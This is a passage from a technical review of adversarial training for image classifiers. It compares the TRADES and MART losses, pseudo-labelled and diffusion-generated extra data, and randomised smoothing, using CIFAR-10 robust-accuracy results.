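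| Training | Network | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, no extra images | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| KL term alone on extra images | WideResNet-28-10 | 83.2% | 56.5% |
| Full TRADES loss with pseudo-labels | WideResNet-28-10 | 89.7% | 62.5% |

Without pseudo-labels, unlabelled images have only the KL term, which gives a small part of the gain in robustness and none of the gain in natural accuracy. This fits the earlier analysis of misclassified images, in which only the cross-entropy term corrects a stable mistake.

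Consistency training also relies on the robust network's own predictions, which are much less accurate than those of a separate ordinary network. Making these predictions more decisive did not help. On a smaller network, penalising undecided predictions on the unlabelled images lowered robust accuracy from 53.6% to 43.4% with a penalty weight of 0.6, and to 15.4% with a weight of 3.

Pseudo-labels also work with other losses. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* combined RST with standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, which raised robust accuracy at the small radius of 2/255 from 77.87% to 83.50%. The main reason unlabelled data help is therefore not that the TRADES penalty needs no labels.

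### Pseudo-labels in MART

Wang and colleagues extended MART in the same way. They took pseudo-labels from an ordinary network and applied the full MART loss to both sets of images, with a separate weight for the unlabelled set. A wrong pseudo-label does more damage in MART than in TRADES, because MART uses the label in the attack, the boosted cross-entropy and the soft weight, while TRADES uses it only in the cross-entropy on the clean image.

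Consider an unlabelled image that the network classifies correctly, with the probabilities of input A in the earlier example: 0.90 for the true class, 0.07 for a second class and 0.03 for a third. Suppose that its pseudo-label is wrongly the second class. The TRADES attack ignores the label, so the attacked prediction is still (0.60, 0.30, 0.10). The MART attack tries to make the second class *less* probable, and might end at (0.96, 0.02, 0.02). With β = λ = 6, the losses are:

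| Term | TRADES | MART |
|---|---|---|
| Main loss, correct label | 0.11 | 0.87 |
| Penalty, correct label | 1.36 | 0.14 |
| Main loss, wrong pseudo-label | 2.66 | 7.13 |
| Penalty, wrong pseudo-label | 1.36 | 0.23 |

The wrong label raises the total TRADES loss from 1.47 to 4.02 and the total MART loss from 1.00 to 7.36. MART's soft weight rises from 0.10 to 0.93 because the network appears to have misclassified the image. The main term in MART pulls towards the wrong class with a strength of 1.46, compared with 0.93 in TRADES. Because MART emphasises misclassified images, it also emphasises wrongly labelled ones, as long as the network has not yet learned the wrong label.

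Carmon and colleagues estimate that 5% to 10% of their selected images, or 25,000 to 50,000, belong to none of the ten classes and so have no correct label.

Wang and colleagues compared their extension with RST and with UAT++, which adds the cross-entropy on attacked images to a KL penalty:

| Method | Natural, 100,000 extra images | PGD-20, 100,000 | Natural, 500,000 extra images | PGD-20, 500,000 |
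|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAT++ | 86.04% | 59.41% | 86.21% | 62.76% |
| RST | 88.24% | 59.60% | 89.70% | 63.10% |
| MART | 86.68% | 61.88% | 86.30% | 65.04% |

MART leads RST by about 2 points in both settings, but only PGD-20 was used for these tests. Under AutoAttack, the released RST network beats the released MART network when both are trained with 500,000 extra images. No one seems to have measured how much of MART's deficit under AutoAttack comes from wrong pseudo-labels. Training MART on SVHN once with pseudo-labels and once with the true labels could measure this.

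### Changing only the loss

In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) varied one part of adversarial training at a time, starting with the loss. They trained a WideResNet-28-10 with each loss, used separate validation images to decide when to stop early, and tested each trained network with a combination of AutoAttack and another targeted attack. On two published networks, this combination gave results within 0.1 points of AutoAttack alone.

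| Loss | Natural, CIFAR-10 only | Robust, CIFAR-10 only | Natural, with 500,000 extra images | Robust, with 500,000 extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.85% | 50.80% | 90.93% | 58.41% |
| TRADES | 82.74% | 51.91% | 88.36% | 59.45% |
| MART | 80.51% | 51.93% | 90.45% | 58.25% |

TRADES is about one point more robust than standard training in both settings, but lowers natural accuracy by 2 to 2.6 points. The gain in robustness is probably real, because ten runs of standard training varied by about 0.25 points, and reporting the better of two runs for TRADES and MART should add only a fraction of a point. MART is as robust as TRADES without extra images but 1.2 points less robust with them. This is consistent with wrong pseudo-labels hurting MART more, but it is weak evidence with so few runs.

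The largest overstatement of MART's robustness came from the same experiments. A WideResNet-70-16 trained with MART, which has about seven times as many weights, kept 71.08% accuracy under PGD-20 but only 60.63% under the stronger attacks. A TRADES network of the same size, trained with the full recipe described below, scored 67.16% under PGD-40 and 65.87% under the stronger attacks. A comparison using PGD alone would therefore favour the MART network, even though it is 5 points less robust under the stronger attacks.

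Gowal and colleagues also trained models with each loss on images produced by its own attack and, in separate runs, on images produced by the other loss's attack.

| Loss | Attack in training | Robust, CIFAR-10 only | Robust, with extra images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | cross-entropy | 50.80% | 58.41% |
| Standard | KL divergence | 48.53% | 56.89% |
| TRADES | cross-entropy | 52.76% | 58.98% |
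| TRADES | KL divergence | 51.91% | 59.45% |

TRADES beats standard training in every case when both use the same attack, so its advantage comes from the training loss, not its attack. When data are scarce, TRADES seems to do slightly worse with the KL attack, which agrees with the earlier evidence that this attack is weak. However, TRADES does better with the KL attack when extra images are used, and the differences are less than a point.

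Standard training can also close most of its gap with TRADES by attacking the training images at a larger radius. When Gowal and colleagues raised this radius from 8/255 to 9.6/255, standard training without extra images reached 51.81% robust accuracy at the usual test radius, 0.1 points behind TRADES. With extra images, it reached 58.77%, 0.7 points behind. Part of TRADES's advantage without extra data may therefore come from choosing a more robust point on the trade-off curve.

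Other small decisions matter as much as the loss. With extra images and standard training, a smooth activation function called Swish added 1.1 points, a larger share of unlabelled images in each batch added 0.95, and weight averaging added 0.7. Selecting the 500,000 images with a different classifier added another 0.7.

The final recipe combines TRADES with Swish, weight averaging and a larger share of unlabelled images. On a WideResNet-28-10, it reached 62.80% accuracy under AutoAttack, 3.3 points more than RST on a network of the same size. Moving to the WideResNet-70-16 added another 3.1 points.

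### Images from diffusion models

The recipe above needs half a million suitable photographs from outside CIFAR-10. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) replaced them with images from generators trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set. An ordinary classifier supplied the pseudo-labels, as in RST.

The gain in robust accuracy depended heavily on which generator made the extra images. Without extra images, the WideResNet-28-10 had 54.44% robust accuracy. Adding one million images from a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture by removing the noise in many small steps, raised this by 6.3 points. Images from two older kinds of generator raised it by 1.6 and 1.1 points.

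To see why, Rebuffi and colleagues took 10,000 images from each source and looked for the most similar image to each one. For the diffusion model's images, this was a CIFAR-10 training image in 22% of cases, a test image in 20%, and another generated image in the rest. The older generators' images mostly resembled each other. CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training image into another, produced images that were most similar to a training image in 84% of cases and to a test image in 4%. The diffusion model therefore seems to fill in more of the space between the training images. Training on its images alone gave better robust accuracy than training on the 50,000 originals alone.

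*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) kept TRADES, with β = 5, and used a newer diffusion model and many more images. (This Wang is not the first author of the MART paper.) The diffusion model generates images of a requested class, so each image comes with its label. With a million images, this gave 63.35% robust accuracy, compared with 62.45% for a version that needed pseudo-labels, which are a classifier's guesses.

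The next table compares the recipe across the three papers. All the networks were trained with TRADES, and the figures are robust accuracies under AutoAttack or the nearly equivalent combination of attacks.

| Extra images | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (2020 recipe) | 54.44% | 57.20% | 30.03% |
| Real photographs (2020) | 62.80% | 65.88% | 36.88% |
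| 1 million generated, with CutMix (2021) | 60.73% | 64.20% | 34.64% |
| 1 million generated, newer model (2023) | 63.35% | 65.54% | 38.69% |
| 20 or 50 million generated, longer training (2023) | 67.31% | 70.69% | 42.67% |

On the smaller network, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by almost 13 points between the first row and the last with the same loss. Natural accuracy also rose, from 84.32% to 92.44%. The last row's results beat every entry on RobustBench in early 2023, including those trained on outside photographs. They are evidence that TRADES works well at this scale, but neither later paper compares it with standard training or MART, so the only measure of what the loss contributes is the one-point lead from 2020.

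Generated images also nearly eliminate robust overfitting. In one 400-epoch run without them, AutoAttack accuracy fell from 54.37% at the best checkpoint to 45.29% at the end. With a million generated images, it was 63.35% at the best checkpoint and 63.50% at the end. The choice of checkpoint, which confused the early comparisons between TRADES and standard training, hardly matters with the generated images.

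Some regularisers stop helping for the same reason. CutMix and AutoAugment each lowered robust accuracy by about half a point when Wang, Pang and colleagues used them in training with a million generated images. Results varied by 0.12 points across five repeated runs, so chance is unlikely to explain the drops. Label smoothing still improved robust accuracy by 0.5 points.

More images help little unless the network and the training time grow too. At 400 epochs, going from 1 million to 50 million images raised the WideResNet-28-10's score by only 1.2 points. With 20 million images, training for 2,400 epochs instead of 400 added 3.6 points in runs that used larger batches. These gains require a lot of computation because each epoch includes an attack on every image in every batch.

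### The trade-off and the loss at larger scale

With a million generated images, β matters less than it did in the original TRADES experiments:

| β | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92.46% | 62.32% |
| 3 | 91.83% | 63.03% |
| 5 | 91.12% | 63.35% |
| 6 | 90.77% | 63.23% |
| 8 | 90.25% | 63.19% |

Raising β from 2 to 5 lowers natural accuracy by 1.3 points and raises robust accuracy by 1.0 point. In the original sweep, the same change lowered natural accuracy by 3.5 points and raised robust accuracy by 2.4, although that sweep used a smaller network and measured robustness under PGD-20. Raising β beyond 5 only lowers natural accuracy. A value of 3 gives almost the same robustness as 5 with higher natural accuracy, so the usual choice of 6 is hard to justify here.

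Changing the loss may still bring small gains. *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training* (2023) gives vulnerable images more weight, as ARoW does. On a WideResNet-28-10 with 20 million generated images, the reweighting raised TRADES's AutoAttack accuracy from 63.03% to 64.31%, with a spread of less than 0.2 points between runs. It raised accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack by a similar amount, 1.5 points, so this method does not share GAIRAT's weakness.

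However, the baseline is doubtful, because Wang, Pang and colleagues had already reached 64.27% with unmodified TRADES, using the same network size, number of images, epochs and batch size. The reweighted loss therefore only matches a well-tuned version of the ordinary one. It might improve that version too, but this comparison doesn't test this.

Results with RST's 500,000 photographs support the same conclusion. *Squeeze Training for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) lists several methods that train a WideResNet-28-10 with these same images. Their AutoAttack accuracies range from 59.54% to 60.75%, compared with 59.53% for RST itself. Years of changes to the training objective thus gained at most 1.2 points, less than half of what Gowal and colleagues gained on the same size of network with better settings.

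Researchers now also use TRADES as a ready-made tool in other fields. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, trained networks on five sets of small medical images with β = 5, ε = 4/255, label smoothing, weight averaging and Swish. Under AutoAttack, these networks kept between 57% and 74% accuracy, depending on the dataset, while ordinary networks kept at most 0.04%. (All figures are averages over the classes, because some classes are much larger than others.)

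Accuracy on unperturbed test images fell sharply on some of the datasets. On images of tissue samples, it fell from 88.55% to 76.08%. But when Mouton and colleagues corrupted the test images with blur, noise, contrast shifts and similar changes, the TRADES network scored 45.78% and the ordinary one 24.89%. Adversarial training can therefore help against changes that no attacker chose and that lie outside the ε-ball. Mouton and colleagues did not test other adversarial losses, so the benefit may not be specific to TRADES.

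### Certified robustness through randomised smoothing

All the robust accuracies above are upper bounds that a better attack could lower. Randomised smoothing gives a lower bound instead. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, lets the network classify each copy, and returns the most common answer. If the winning class has a probability of at least p under noise with standard deviation σ, no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

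$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.90, the guaranteed radius is 0.32.

The network has to classify noisy images well for this to work. Carmon and colleagues trained it with a version of the TRADES loss in which random noise takes the place of the attack:

$$\mathrm{CE}(p(x),y) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\mathcal N(x,\sigma^2 I)}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)$$

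This is stability training, which failed almost completely when Zhang and colleagues tried it as a defence on its own. A smoothed classifier, however, votes over noisy copies of the input at test time, so it needs stability under noise. The guarantee also covers a much smaller ball than the one they tested.

The usual alternative is to train with cross-entropy on noisy images. On a 110-layer ResNet, using the stability loss instead lowered natural accuracy by roughly 3 points and raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 by 13 points. On a WideResNet-28-10, the stability loss was better only at radii above 0.25. The KL term thus helps to certify larger perturbations but somewhat lowers accuracy for small ones.

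Extra data helped here as well. At an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, the 500,000 pseudo-labelled images raised certified accuracy from 58.6% to 63.8% and natural accuracy from 77.9% to 80.7%. These figures were obtained without an attack, so they do not depend on whether an attack suited the whole system. The guarantee is statistical because it rests on 10,000 noisy copies of each image, but the chance of error is only 0.1% per image.

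The method does not extend to the usual radius of 8/255. An image has 3,072 values, so a perturbation that changes each of them by ε has a Euclidean length of ε√3072. For 2/255 this length is 0.435, which requires a winning probability of about 96%. For 8/255 it is 1.74, but even if all 10,000 copies receive the same label, the test can only establish that the winning probability is at least 99.93%, which gives a radius of 0.80. More noise would increase the radius but would also make the images harder to recognise.

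### Pre-training and purification

Another way to use outside data is to train on it first. In the comparison by Carmon and colleagues, a network with adversarial pre-training on ImageNet had 57.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ordinary PGD attacks, about 5 points less than RST. An attack with 1,000 restarts lowered its accuracy to 52.9%, measured on a tenth of the test images. The two networks differ in both outside data and training method, so the gap is weak evidence about the TRADES loss.

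Diffusion models can also serve as a defence at test time. In adversarial purification, each image passes through the diffusion model to remove the perturbation before classification. Several such defences have high reported accuracy under AutoAttack. Wang, Pang and colleagues used the diffusion model only during training, because purification makes each prediction take at least tens of times more computation and depends on random steps that standard attacks handle badly. Attacks that transfer from another network or target the intermediate steps may still succeed against it. A TRADES network trained on generated images is an ordinary deterministic classifier, so AutoAttack tests it much more reliably.
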